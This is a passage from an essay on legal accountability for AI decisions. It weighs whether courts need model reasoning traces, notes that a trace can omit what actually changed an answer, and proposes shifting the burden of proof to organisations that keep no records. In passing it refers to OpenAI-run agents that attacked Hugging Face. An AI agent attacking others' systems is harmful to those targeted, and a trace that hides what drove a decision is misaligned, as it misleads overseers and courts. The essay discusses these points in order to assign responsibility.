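A more basic objection is that responsibility need not depend on reading a machine's reasoning. Nobody needed a trace to establish that OpenAI had run the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A court can order a company to compensate people injured by its product without examining the product's reasoning, and a lender can be liable for discriminatory results whatever reasoning its model wrote down. Human decision-makers' reasoning is often hidden too, and courts have long had to judge them by their actions,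 documents and answers under questioning.

Traces could make accountability worse if courts trusted them too much. A lender accused of using address history could produce a trace that mentions only the 40 per cent limit and present it as proof of innocence. This would be weak evidence, because a trace can omit what changed the answer. A better test would be to rerun the application with a different address history, which requires the inputs and the model more than the trace.

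These objections are persuasive about who should pay, but less so about how to find out what went wrong. OpenAI cannot learn from paying compensation whether to change its training, its test or the isolation of its agents. An injured person may also have to prove that the system caused the harm, which the sub-postmasters could not do for years. One answer is to shift the burden of proof to an organisation that has not kept records. If the invented applicant claimed that the three addresses led to her refusal, and the lender had kept neither the inputs nor the trace, the lender would have to prove that the addresses did not.
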